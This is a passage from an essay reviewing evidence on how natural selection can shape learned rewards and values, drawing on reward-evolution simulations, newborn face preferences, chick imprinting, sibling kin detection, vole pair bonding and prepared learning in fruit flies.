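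The 370-fold improvement mostly reflects how badly this learner suited its world. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just visited would need a reward for novelty much less. Singh and colleagues accept this, and say that a major function of such rewards is to make up for the learner's limitations. The optimal reward therefore always depends on the learner. A change in an animal's memory or lifespan could change which rewards serve it best, even in the same environment.

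These experiments also gave fitness-based rewards an advantage by using meals as a stand-in for offspring, so the animals got the reward as soon as they ate. As Marblestone noted, a reward for actual offspring would come far too late.

### Curious monkeys

Real animals also seem to have rewards for things that bring no immediate benefit. The psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory held that all motivation came from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal had learned to associate with meeting them. On that theory, a monkey would enjoy exploring only if exploration had previously led to food or some other relief.

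Several experimental results fit Hull's theory poorly. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours with no other reward. Other researchers found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and that rats would cross electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys also pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

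Singh and colleagues cite two arguments against the idea that the animals learned to enjoy these things. The first is that children begin to explore soon after birth, which leaves little time for learning, although even a very young infant has had many hours of experience. The second argument is stronger. A learned reward usually loses its power unless the animal continues to experience it together with the original one, as when a bell stops exciting a dog that no longer gets meat. The opportunity to explore keeps its power without being paired with another reward.

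Curiosity therefore looks like an innate drive, and it is useful because an animal that has explored its surroundings can find food and escape routes later. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive success. Sex relates to it more directly than play does, but even sex only makes offspring more likely. In this sense no innate drive refers to fitness itself, not even the ones that people readily accept as products of selection.

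### What a learner would have to know

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about preferences, which they usually describe with a utility function that gives a number to each possible outcome. In 2006 Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked which utility function evolution should favor. Their answer, quoted by Singh and colleagues, depends on what the agent knows. An agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world does best by maximizing its expected number of descendants, and would do strictly worse if it also valued intermediate things such as eating and sex. For an agent without that understanding, there is "evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions."

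An ancestral woman whose only goal was to have descendants would have needed to work out that sex leads to birth nine months later, which foods harm an unborn child, and whether a quarrel with her sister might matter in ten years. One life provides very little evidence on such questions. Selection has acted on different preferences across enormous numbers of lives, so a liking for ripe fruit or a sister's company can reflect facts that no individual could have discovered.

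This answers the claim that a reward must be crude if it leaves out fitness. For a poorly informed learner, leaving it out may be an improvement. But the argument depends on the world staying much the same, because a preference for an intermediate goal helps only while reaching that goal still leads to descendants. A well-informed agent that cared directly about descendants could change its behavior when that connection broke.

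A reward can refer to fitness if somebody else provides the information. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave simulated agents a reward that included the gains of their relatives:

$$r_i^* = P_i + h\,P_j$$

Here $P_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $P_j$ is the other agent's, and $h$ is the share of their genes that match. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$. There were 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each, and every agent could tell the others apart.

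The agents learned to cooperate with those for whom $hb$ exceeded $c$, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the reward included only their own payoff, they never cooperated. But the agents had a computer to compare their genes and add up the payoffs. An animal has to rely on cues such as a shared childhood home, so it is rewarded for something that used to accompany fitness.

### Letting the rewards evolve

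Singh and his co-authors scored every reward function on their lists. This shows that good rewards exist, but not that mutation and selection can find them. Other researchers have let reward functions evolve in simulated populations whose members learn their behavior.

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each agent two neural networks. One chose the agent's actions, and the other evaluated the results and trained the first. Both networks evolved. However, Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these quantities determined which agents reproduced and which died. Evolution only had to produce a network that rated more health and energy as good. An animal has no such direct measure of its chances of surviving and reproducing, though hunger and pain perhaps come close.

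Batali and Grundy made the problem harder. Their worlds had sixteen possible states and four possible actions. Each state had a fitness value of −1, 0 or +1, but the agents received only a string of four ones and zeros identifying the state. As in the earlier model, a reward network trained an action network. The reward network could not learn during an agent's life and could improve only over generations, as agents with better networks left more copies of them. Each population had 60 agents.

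The researchers compared these learners with agents whose behavior was entirely innate. The table gives the average fitness per action after 200 generations for the simplest type of agent. A pass is one encounter with each of the sixteen states.

| World | Innate behavior | Learning for 100 passes | Learning for 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
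| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. Fitness included the mistakes that agents made while they were still learning, so a learner had to end up considerably better than an innate agent to have higher fitness overall. In small-world, it was fairly easy to evaluate states and to learn where each action led, but harder to encode the right action for every state directly. Evolution could therefore provide the evaluation of states, while each agent learned where its actions led. Splitting the problem this way made it no easier in the other two worlds. An evolved reward is therefore most useful where what is good for an animal is simpler and more constant than the ways of getting it.

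### Useful distortions

The evolved reward networks were far from accurate. In small-world, the correlation between reward and fitness rose to only about 0.7. One agent's network gave high rewards to all four states with a fitness of +1 and low rewards to all four with −1, but it also gave high rewards to three of the eight neutral states.

This exaggeration was useful. In Batali and Grundy's state 12, two actions lead to a harmful state, two lead to neutral states, and none leads to a good one. The agent's learning rule classes every outcome as either a success or a failure. If only good states had counted as successes, all four actions would have been failures, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer the harmless ones. Because its reward network overvalued one of the neutral states, the agent learned to go there and avoid the harm. An agent with a different design evolved almost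 exactly the same exaggerations in another simulation of the same world, so they were probably not an accident.

A third kind of agent learned by prediction. Its model network learned which state would follow each action, and its innate reward network evaluated the predicted states. The predictions became distorted too. One evolved agent in effect merged each state with another of equal fitness, so it predicted as if there were only eight states. Over the generations, the models became slightly less accurate while the agents' fitness rose. The distortion arose because the agents inherited the model network's starting weights, which let selection bias what they learned to predict. Selection can therefore shape self-supervised learning, even though the error signal contains no information about fitness.

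Those starting weights complicate the main result as well, because some of the agents' success came from inherited tendencies to act in certain ways. Batali and Grundy therefore ran another version in which the networks that learned to choose actions began with random weights in every generation, so the agents had to learn their behavior from scratch. In the simplest type of agent, the reward networks became about as accurate as before, and in another type they became more accurate. Selection can therefore build a useful reward for a learner that starts from scratch, although both types had lower fitness than agents that inherited their starting weights.

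### Births and deaths without a scorekeeper

In all these worlds except Ackley and Littman's, the experimenters assigned the fitness values. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used no such values, and nobody ranked the agents or chose the parents. Its circular agents moved around a walled area, gaining energy from food and losing it by moving and by staying alive. At each step, an agent was more likely to have a child if it had plenty of energy, and more likely to die if it was old or short of energy.

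A child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but not its parent's behavior. Its action network started with random weights, so it had to learn how to move and eat from scratch. The reward at each step was

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

where $n$ is the number of pieces of food the agent has just eaten and $|a|$ is how hard it is pushing itself along. Only the two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, evolved. They started close to zero, which means that the first agents had almost no preferences.

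In all five runs, the food weight was positive in nearly all the agents after 300 to 400 generations, and usually greater than 4. A liking for food had evolved because agents that liked it learned to find it, and so lived to have more children. This is the same process as in the fruit example, except that the advantage came from the simulated world instead of an assumed number.

The weight for movement was less consistent. In three runs it became slightly negative, which, like fatigue, would save energy by discouraging needless movement. In the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, much as the reward for novelty helped the bird. Chance may also have contributed, because repeated mutations alone can carry a weight far from zero in either direction. When the researchers kept moving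 the food from one corner to another, the weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

Selection had less effect when food was easy to find. In a smaller area with denser food, agents lived about nineteen times as long on average, and the food weight rarely became large, presumably because even agents with little interest in food came across enough of it. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and the weight was small, so the average weight hardly changed.

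Kanagawa and Doya also added poison, a second kind of food that drained energy. Agents could distinguish it from ordinary food, and it had its own reward weight. In most runs that weight became positive, meaning the agents found poison rewarding. They survived because they liked ordinary food even more and there was more of it. The weights for food with little nutrition were similarly unpredictable, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. These results are awkward for anyone who expects selection to tune every drive, because it seems to have controlled the most important reward firmly and the lesser ones quite loosely. If animals are similar, some of their minor likes and dislikes may have no evolutionary purpose.

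Evolution could adjust only two weights in this model, or three with the extra food. The researchers had already decided that the reward would depend on food and movement, so no mutation could produce a liking for, say, open spaces or the company of other agents. A real genome allows far more possibilities, most of them useless, and a useful new reward may first require a new circuit to detect what it rewards.

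### Rewards for other people's success

Social rewards are harder to evolve, because the benefit goes to someone else. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studied this with two games for five players. In one, the players gathered apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning brought no reward, so each player was better off leaving it to the others. In the other, apples grew back only where some remained nearby, so greedy picking ruined the orchard for everyone.

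Each player received its ordinary reward for apples plus an extra reward from a small neural network. The network's inputs were how well each player had recently done or expected to do. Depending on its weights, the network could reward or penalize a player for the others' success. The weights evolved, while the players learned how to play.

Wang and colleagues note that, in evolutionary theory, altruistic rewards should not evolve if each player has its own reward network and meets the others at random. A player that enjoys cleaning just feeds its selfish neighbors. The researchers therefore tried pairing cooperative players with one another. They also tried giving all five players in a game the same reward network, with selection favoring networks whose groups collected the most in total. They report that sharing a network solved the dilemmas without anyone designing the extra reward by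 hand. This resembles Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1, since every player that benefits from the cleaning has the same reward network as the one that cleans.

Concern for others can therefore evolve as a reward if its benefits go often enough to others who share it. The experiment is less informative about learning from scratch, because successful players also passed on their learned action networks. It also gave the reward network a direct measure of how well every other player was doing. Human genes have no such measure, and Byrnes has not yet solved this problem for loyalty.

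## How innate biases guide what is learned and valued

Genes cannot measure how well other people are doing, but they can influence which people a baby looks at and how the baby feels near them. Experience then supplies details that no genome could contain, such as a particular woman's face. Turner's critics think that such simple mechanisms can give genes a good deal of control over complicated learned values. Researchers have tested the idea in newborn babies, chicks, voles, and human siblings.

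### What prediction leaves open

Much of what a brain knows probably comes from self-supervised learning. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which, about five times a second, signals from many areas of the cortex set up a prediction in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A short burst from an area closer to the senses then replaces this prediction with what actually happened. Connections strengthen where activity rises from prediction to outcome, and weaken where it falls.

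Jang and colleagues tested this rule on pairs of connected neurons in a dish. When they drove both neurons at 25 pulses per second for a tenth of a second and then at 50, the connection grew stronger. The opposite order weakened it, and a steady rate of either 25 or 50 left it unchanged. The result supports the rule, but one such experiment isn't enough to justify O'Reilly's conclusion that no other current theory is adequate.

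A rule like this doesn't depend on whether an outcome was good or bad, but selection can still influence what an animal learns by it. Selection can affect what the animal attends to, because a brain learns most about what is in front of it. Selection can also affect the wiring, which determines what each region has to predict. In O'Reilly's account, the first visual area of the cortex provides the outcomes that train the next one, while a region with inputs from the gut would learn about the gut. Selection can also change the strength of connections before learning starts and affect how a concept becomes connected to reward. It can make some associations easier to learn than others, as breeders have done with fruit flies.

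### What newborns look at

Attention is the easiest of these to study in people. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) report in *Origins of Knowledge* that a few hours after birth, babies follow a simple moving drawing of a face better than a blank shape, a scrambled face or an upside-down one. *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention* reports that newborns also look longer at upright face-like patterns and turn towards them more often.

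John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this with two mechanisms. One, which they called Conspec, contains a rough innate description of a face and directs the baby's attention to anything that fits. The other, Conlern, learns what particular people look like.

Newborns may prefer faces because of general visual biases, without having an innate description of a face. *Face Processing in Early Development* reports that they prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not the patterns resemble faces. This may be because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* reports that newborns also look longer at a shape if most of the elements inside it are at its wider end, even when the shape is a triangle or a trapezoid. A face fits both biases because it has two eyes in its wide upper part and one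 mouth below.

The baby would learn much the same things under either explanation. Few things near a newborn except faces are top-heavy in this way, so either mechanism would lead the baby to look at faces often in its first weeks. The choice of explanation matters more for whether selection produced the bias to draw attention to faces. If the preference comes from the general layout of the retina, attention to faces could be a useful by-product.

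The comparison with chicks makes pure luck a less likely explanation. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face also approach face-like patterns. Both chicks and human newborns prefer the movement of a walking animal to the same figure turning rigidly, and prefer objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only when something hits them. A sensitive patch of retina would not explain why all these preferences are for features of living things. Versace and Vallortigara suggest that social species may share an innate system for detecting living things, and propose comparing these species with tortoises, which get no parental care after hatching.

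Some evidence suggests that newborns' attraction to faces depends on areas below the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, while later face processing relies more on the cortex. This fits Byrnes's account of a separate innate visual system. At three months, babies no longer consistently prefer top-heavy patterns, but by then they have had weeks to learn about the faces around them.

Attention can influence what a person comes to like or fear, even though looking at something is not the same as liking it. One reader of Turner's essay noted that psychologists used to propose an innate fear of snakes and spiders, whereas more recent research suggests that people pay extra attention to such shapes. Someone who gets a fright near a snake is then more likely to blame the snake than the tree beside it.

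### Evolving a better place to start

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) gave each artificial neural network a set of starting weights (the strengths of its connections before learning), trained it briefly and measured how well it performed. The most successful networks passed on their starting weights, with small random changes, to the next generation. The next generation inherited nothing that the networks had learned, which makes this experiment closer to natural selection than the one by Shuvaev and colleagues, who copied learned connections back into the code.

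In one task, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at the task before training than the first generation, but they learned far faster. With ordinary training, they took an average of 148 passes through the data to exceed 99 percent accuracy, compared with 1,597 for unevolved networks.

The order of learning changed too. An ordinary network learns to tell plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. The evolved networks learned all these distinctions at about the same time.

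A second task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 steps. The evolved networks lasted about five steps, no better than untrained ones, which lasted about seven. Yet they pushed the platform in the same direction as successful networks more often than expected by chance. Selection apparently favored part of a good strategy, even though that part was useless without further learning.

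There is a duller possible explanation for the faster learning in the first task. Every generation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight. Over 4,000 generations, the noise alone would build up to about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 0.63$$

whereas the original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks of this type often learn faster when they start with larger weights, and they may also stop learning categories in such a neat order. Midler and Pan Vazquez don't report a comparison with networks that accumulated the same noise without selection. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the tenfold improvement came from selection.

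They also acknowledge that genes don't specify the strength of individual synapses, and suggest treating the network's connections as links between whole parts of a brain. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence about animals. Batali and Grundy's simulation supports the same idea more directly, because its evolved starting weights distorted the agents' learned predictions in ways that raised their fitness.

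### How a chick learns its mother

Imprinting is a clear example of an innate bias guiding a learned preference. A newly hatched chick follows its mother and learns to recognize her. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews decades of experiments on how it does so.

The chick starts with a rough preference. A chick that has never seen a hen will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, responding mainly to the head and neck. It will also approach a stuffed duck or polecat, though the polecat is a predator. The preference does not appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator. Handling them is stressful enough to bring it out, and McCabe suggests that being alone would have the same effect in nature.

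This preference keeps the chick near a hen while it learns what she looks like. Learning is easiest in the first few days. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* reports that thyroid hormone flowing into the brain opens this sensitive period, and that blocking the flow prevents imprinting. If no suitable object appears, the period can last a few days longer, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*.

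A chick that spends fifteen minutes with a rotating red box can form a preference for it that lasts at least two days. An hour of exposure doesn't strengthen the preference, but helps it last if the chick then meets something new. Soon after a chick has learned an object, it goes through a phase of preferring things that look slightly different, which would encourage it to look at its mother from new angles. After four 50-minute sessions, a chick can distinguish one stuffed fowl from another with similar plumage.

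The chick stores much of this in a small region of its forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. If researchers remove the region before training, the chick doesn't imprint. In trained chicks, the number of neurons there that respond to the object rises, falls, and then reaches about three times its original level by the next day. Sleep also affects imprinting. Chicks that could rest soon after training later scored 85 on a scale where 50 means no preference and 100 means complete preference, while chicks that researchers kept disturbing scored 56.

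Chicks can easily imprint on the wrong thing. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks in laboratories imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays. They attach more strongly to objects that chicks approach spontaneously, so the innate preference still has some influence. A chick reared by a hen imprints on her because she is there.

### A region and a time instead of an address

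Turner argued that genes cannot connect anything to a learned concept because they cannot know which neurons will hold it. One experiment McCabe describes suggests a way around this. Researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM of chicks for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. When later shown flashing lights, the chicks approached the one that flashed at the rate of the pulses. Pulses in two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

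The chicks apparently treated a rhythm as they would treat their mother, because it had reached the right part of the brain. If approach depends on whatever the IMM has stored during the first few days, genes only need to specify a region and a time, not which neurons in that region will represent the hen.

This is an interpretation, and another finding complicates it. Over the day after training, a second memory of the object forms in an unknown location outside the IMM, and chicks can then recognize the object even without the IMM. Whatever makes the chick approach its mother must be able to use this second memory too.

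Turner and Pope accept that imprinting happens, but Turner says it is not a counterexample because it starts from things the chick can sense directly. Turner is right about how imprinting starts, but the argument seems less convincing about the result, because the chick becomes attached to one particular hen, and no innate circuit could have told her apart from the others.

### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell thinks much of human motivation develops in a similar way, and calls the general process proxy matching. The genome builds a simple circuit that detects a proxy, a cue that usually accompanied something that mattered for fitness. As the brain learns, the circuit's activity matches one learned concept better than the alternatives. That concept gradually takes over the circuit's role, and can then be far more precise than the circuit.

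Suppose an innate circuit responds equally to every large moving thing, and a chick sees such things 1,000 times in its first days: its mother 940 times, a cow 40 times and a dog 20 times. If attachment to each grows in proportion to how often the circuit responds to it, 94 percent of the attachment will go to the mother. The circuit can't distinguish a hen from a cow, but the chick attaches mainly to its mother because she is the large moving thing it sees most often in the farmyard. In an incubator where the only large moving thing is a red box, all of the attachment will go to the box.

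Byrnes's Thought Assessors would work in much the same way, by learning which thoughts predict an innate signal. Another reader of Turner's essay pointed out that the process could take two forms. The innate signal might attach directly to a learned concept, which the brain then uses to make decisions. Or it might act as reward, so that the animal learns whatever concepts and habits help it get more reward. Imprinting is compatible with both, and shard theory requires only the second.

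Cannell applies the idea to jealousy. Innate cues of face and body first help attach desire to a particular person. The brain then attends closely to that person, and other innate circuits respond to signs of attraction such as smiles, eye contact and touching. Together these could detect when the desired person wants somebody else. Empathy could start from innate responses to faces and voices, and later extend to feelings that a person only imagines.

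Turner replied that this still didn't show that the genome reliably locates learned concepts. Cannell answered that it does so reliably only when an animal's early surroundings are normal, and that the theory predicts mistakes like imprinting on a person or a glider. Turner also asked another critic to name a specific proxy for the thought that someone is cheating. Cannell thinks anger at inanimate objects may be a sign of one, because it looks like a misdirected mechanism for punishing people. But a man who kicks a jammed door may just be frustrated, and frustration doesn't require an innate response to cheating.

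Proxy matching is well supported as an explanation of how a chick becomes attached to its mother, but much more speculative as an explanation of how people come to value justice. Researchers can too easily invent a plausible cue for any emotion after the fact, so a good test requires naming the cue in advance and checking whether people who experienced more of it feel differently.

### Signals from inside the body

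Jan Kulveit argues that Turner's account leaves out many of the signals available to the genome. Long before animals had a cortex, they had systems for controlling growth, finding food and avoiding danger, and even organisms without neurons pursue fairly complicated goals. The parts of the brain that evolved later receive information from these older systems as sensations from inside the body, such as hunger or a pounding heart. Kulveit thinks genes specify many goals in terms of those sensations.

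Kulveit explains this with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain acts to make some of its predictions come true. Genes could fix a prediction that the body is not hungry, which experience could not change. A hungry animal would then have a prediction error that it could remove only by eating, and it would learn about food to do so. Adding this fixed prediction, which is in effect an innate preference, answers the worry that an animal trying to reduce its prediction errors would sit in a dark burrow until it starved.

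The brain would also connect its concepts to these goals automatically, so the location of each concept would not need to be specified in advance. For example, if the sight of an armed stranger makes the heart race, a brain that tries to predict its own heartbeat will learn the connection and start to take armed strangers into account when it plans.

The rats that suddenly wanted salt illustrate the bodily half of this. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older control systems, but asked how anyone knew that these systems gave the genome access to abstract ideas. Turner also didn't see how they made love for family easier to specify, though family did not seem very inaccessible, since some relatives are usually close enough to see or hear.

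That question about abstract ideas is hard for Kulveit to answer. The brain can learn about swindles from a bodily signal only if the body already reacts to swindles differently from other unpleasant events. If that reaction depends on first understanding the swindle, something else must have connected that understanding to the body. Hunger doesn't have this problem because the body can react to an empty stomach without interpreting it. Bodily signals therefore let the genome influence what the brain learns about many needs and dangers, but not obviously what it learns about deceit.

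### Brothers and sisters

Sibling detection is a better test of whether innate cues can influence complicated social values, because Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, predicted how people would use two cues to recognize siblings. One cue, seeing their mother with the newborn, is available only to the older sibling, so the younger has to rely on the other, years of living together. On their account, the brain combines the cues into an estimate of relatedness, which affects both willingness to help and sexual aversion.

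More than 600 people took part in the surveys. Among younger siblings, spending more years together was associated with more help, more disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling, and stronger moral opposition to incest in general. Among older siblings who had seen their mother with the newborn, the number of years together predicted none of these.

The two cues tend to occur together, so the researchers had to separate them. In 128 pairs, seeing the mother with the newborn had a correlation of 0.32 with how much the older sibling helped the younger one. Years together had a correlation of 0.24 with help, and of 0.66 with the other cue. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ after removing the influence of $c$ is

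$$r_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

For the sight of the mother with the newborn, this gives

$$\frac{0.32 - 0.66 \times 0.24}{\sqrt{(1-0.66^2)(1-0.24^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

The same calculation for years lived together gives a correlation of only 0.04. Older siblings therefore seem to use the more reliable cue when they have it, as Lieberman and colleagues predicted. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in how much people helped. The result also depends heavily on the few older siblings who hadn't seen their mother with the newborn, since 84 percent had. The families of those few may have differed in other ways.

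The results about belief are especially relevant to Turner. The number of years people had spent with a sibling predicted their feelings towards that sibling, even when they believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. The mechanism apparently attaches feelings to a particular person the child already knows, and doesn't depend on the concept of a genetic relative, which a child may not acquire for years.

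To recognize its own mother with a baby, a child must already have learned who its mother is. If something like imprinting has made her special to the child, that learned attachment can help create the next one. A few simple innate mechanisms could therefore achieve more together than any of them could alone.

### How well the sibling findings have held up

The evidence on helping has held up fairly well. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) reports six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, which again found that both cues mattered. Seeing a father with the newborn made no difference. Lieberman was one of the researchers, so the replication is not fully independent. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families with step- and half-siblings, found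 that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

The evidence for sexual aversion between siblings is more doubtful. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgment, but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not show the same pattern. Lieberman and colleagues had found roughly the reverse for moral judgment. Both comparisons used little data.

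Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, asked 1,863 adults about behavior as well as feelings. About 13 percent reported some sexual contact with a sibling. Having seen one's mother with the newborn did not predict it (the odds ratio was 0.96 overall and 1.12 for older siblings, where 1 means no relationship). Closer contact in childhood was associated with lower odds of sexual contact (odds ratio 0.83), but not after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

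We can learn little from that adjustment, because the other factors included disgust and sexual interest. If living together prevents incest by making siblings unattractive to each other, adjusting for attraction will hide that effect. The failure of the maternal cue is harder to dismiss, because it appeared before any adjustment. But the survey included contact that the other sibling had started or forced, and many cases began in childhood, when an aversion that affects mate choice may not yet have developed.

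The best-known evidence for sexual aversion between people raised together came from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children of the same age ate, bathed and slept together. In the 1970s, Joseph Shepher found that only 14 of 2,769 married couples had grown up in the same peer group. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a later analysis that found this was close to the number expected given the available partners. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way, and more than half had felt moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer.

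A survey of 49 people by Lieberman and Lobel, which Shor also discusses, found that men who had lived with a female peer for longer were less attracted to her. Women showed the opposite pattern. Growing up together may well reduce attraction somewhat, but it clearly doesn't prevent it. People also disapproved of sex between siblings far more than of sex between peers, although the peers had spent more time together, so culture or some further cue of kinship must contribute a good deal.

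### Voles and their partners

Biologists can change voles' genes to see what happens, which survey researchers cannot do with people. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while closely related meadow voles are promiscuous. Researchers commonly measure a bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger over three hours. The preference is learned, since a vole can't prefer a particular partner before meeting it.

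In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the gene for a vasopressin receptor to the forebrains of male meadow voles. Vasopressin is a hormone that also carries signals in the brain, and prairie voles naturally have more of these receptors there. The treated voles developed a much stronger preference for their partners.

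In this case, a small genetic change affected a specific learned attachment. The added gene probably made it easier for the male's brain to associate reward with whichever female he had mated with, but it contained no information about any particular female. The change worked only because meadow voles already had the other necessary circuits, including those for telling one vole from another.

A later experiment shows that it is easy to overestimate the role of a single gene. Drug studies had suggested that prairie voles could not form bonds without the receptor for oxytocin, a related hormone. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), by Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, reports the results of deleting the receptor's gene in three separate lines of prairie voles. Males and females without the receptor still preferred their partners, and they raised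 their young to weaning.

Other systems may have compensated as the animals developed, or the drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor. Either way, bonding seems to depend on several overlapping mechanisms, so a single mutation is less likely to destroy it, and a gene can influence an attachment without being necessary for it.

### Which concepts genes could reach

Turner's list of things the genome cannot detect includes some concepts with good early cues and others with none. The table gives judgments about the genome's indirect influence, through learning, on the main concepts and on the fear of death.

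| Concept | Cues an innate circuit could use | How far genes could probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Faces, voices, a shared home, one's mother with a newborn | Attachment to particular relatives, but not the idea of genetic kinship |
| A partner's infidelity | The partner's smell and touch, signs of attraction to someone else | Attachment to the partner, with good evidence in voles; jealousy is plausible but untested |
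| Another person's higher status | Size, posture, gaze, tone of voice | Status that people display in person, but not a job title |
| Death | Pain, heights, sudden loud noises | Particular dangers, but not death itself |
| Being scammed | Losing something, signs of hostility | Anger at the loss, but probably not at the deceit |
| Seeking power | None that is specific to power | Only the things that power brings, such as food or deference |
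| Sunk costs, or whether a story is real | None known | Probably not at all |

The entries for status and jealousy are the least certain, because nobody has traced the circuits or tested the proposed cues as thoroughly as those for siblings. Family is the clearest case in which Turner's conclusion was too pessimistic. Turner could correctly reply that none of these circuits gives direct access, because none responds only to thoughts about family, and the kibbutz children suggest that the mechanism can respond to people who are not family at all. But a gene variant can spread without direct access, provided that most ancestral children who shared a home were relatives.

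The cues are most useful for attaching value to particular people and places that are present while a child is learning, and much less useful for ideas that arrive later, in words. For example, a man may be furious when he reads a bank statement and realizes that his accountant has cheated him, but evolution could not have built a circuit that distinguishes that statement from any other sheet of paper.

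## Breeding experiments and twin studies

In the meadow vole experiment, researchers inserted the extra vasopressin receptor genes, so the results showed how a genetic change can affect an attachment, but not that selection would favor such a change. To study selection, biologists breed animals for many generations and observe what changes. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In artificial selection, the experimenter chooses the parents, for instance the birds with the biggest beaks. In experimental evolution, the experimenter changes the surroundings, perhaps by providing only large seeds, but does not choose which birds breed. If beaks get bigger over the generations, either experiment shows that beak size can evolve, but the one with large seeds also suggests why it might do so in nature.

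Fruit flies suit both methods. A generation takes about two weeks, so fifty generations take about two years.

### Why rats blame the taste

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill and gave others an electric shock. The ill rats later avoided the flavor but still drank plain water that came with the light and the click. The shocked rats did the opposite.

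Both groups had experienced the taste, the light and the click together, so a learner that treated all signals alike should have learned to avoid all three. Psychologists call this readiness to learn some associations faster than others "prepared learning". Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, add that rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, although most associations form only between events seconds or minutes apart. This makes sense for an animal that eats many things, because bad food takes time to cause illness and can be recognized by taste more often than by sound.

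The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. An adult rat has eaten thousands of meals and might have learned from them that tastes are linked to how its stomach feels. Aimee Dunlap, a biologist, told the University of Missouri–St. Louis's news site (UMSL, 2014) that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

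### Flies that learned from color or smell

Dunlap and David Stephens tested the explanation in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014). They gave fruit flies egg-laying sites that differed in color and smell, and added quinine, which flies find bitter, to some of them. They controlled how reliably color and smell each indicated quinine. For some populations, smell was a good guide to where eggs would do well and color was a poor one, and for others the reverse was true.

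A simple calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose smell is always right and color is right half the time. A fly that goes by smell always chooses well. A fly that gives both signals equal weight chooses well when they agree, which is half the time, and has to guess when they conflict, so it chooses well 75 percent of the time. If every good choice produces one surviving egg, the first fly leaves 1.33 times as many offspring as the second. Learning about color is harmful here because it interferes with learning about smell.

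After 40 generations, the flies had changed much as this reasoning predicts. Flies from populations where smell was reliable and color was not had become more sensitive to a pairing of quinine with smell and less sensitive to a pairing with color. Other populations had evolved to learn color better than smell.

This is direct evidence that selection can influence what animals learn. Each fly still had to learn which smell went with bitter quinine, and the bitterness it learned from was not a measure of fitness. Selection changed which of the available facts the flies learned but, as far as anyone knows, not how much they disliked quinine.

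### Breeding better learners

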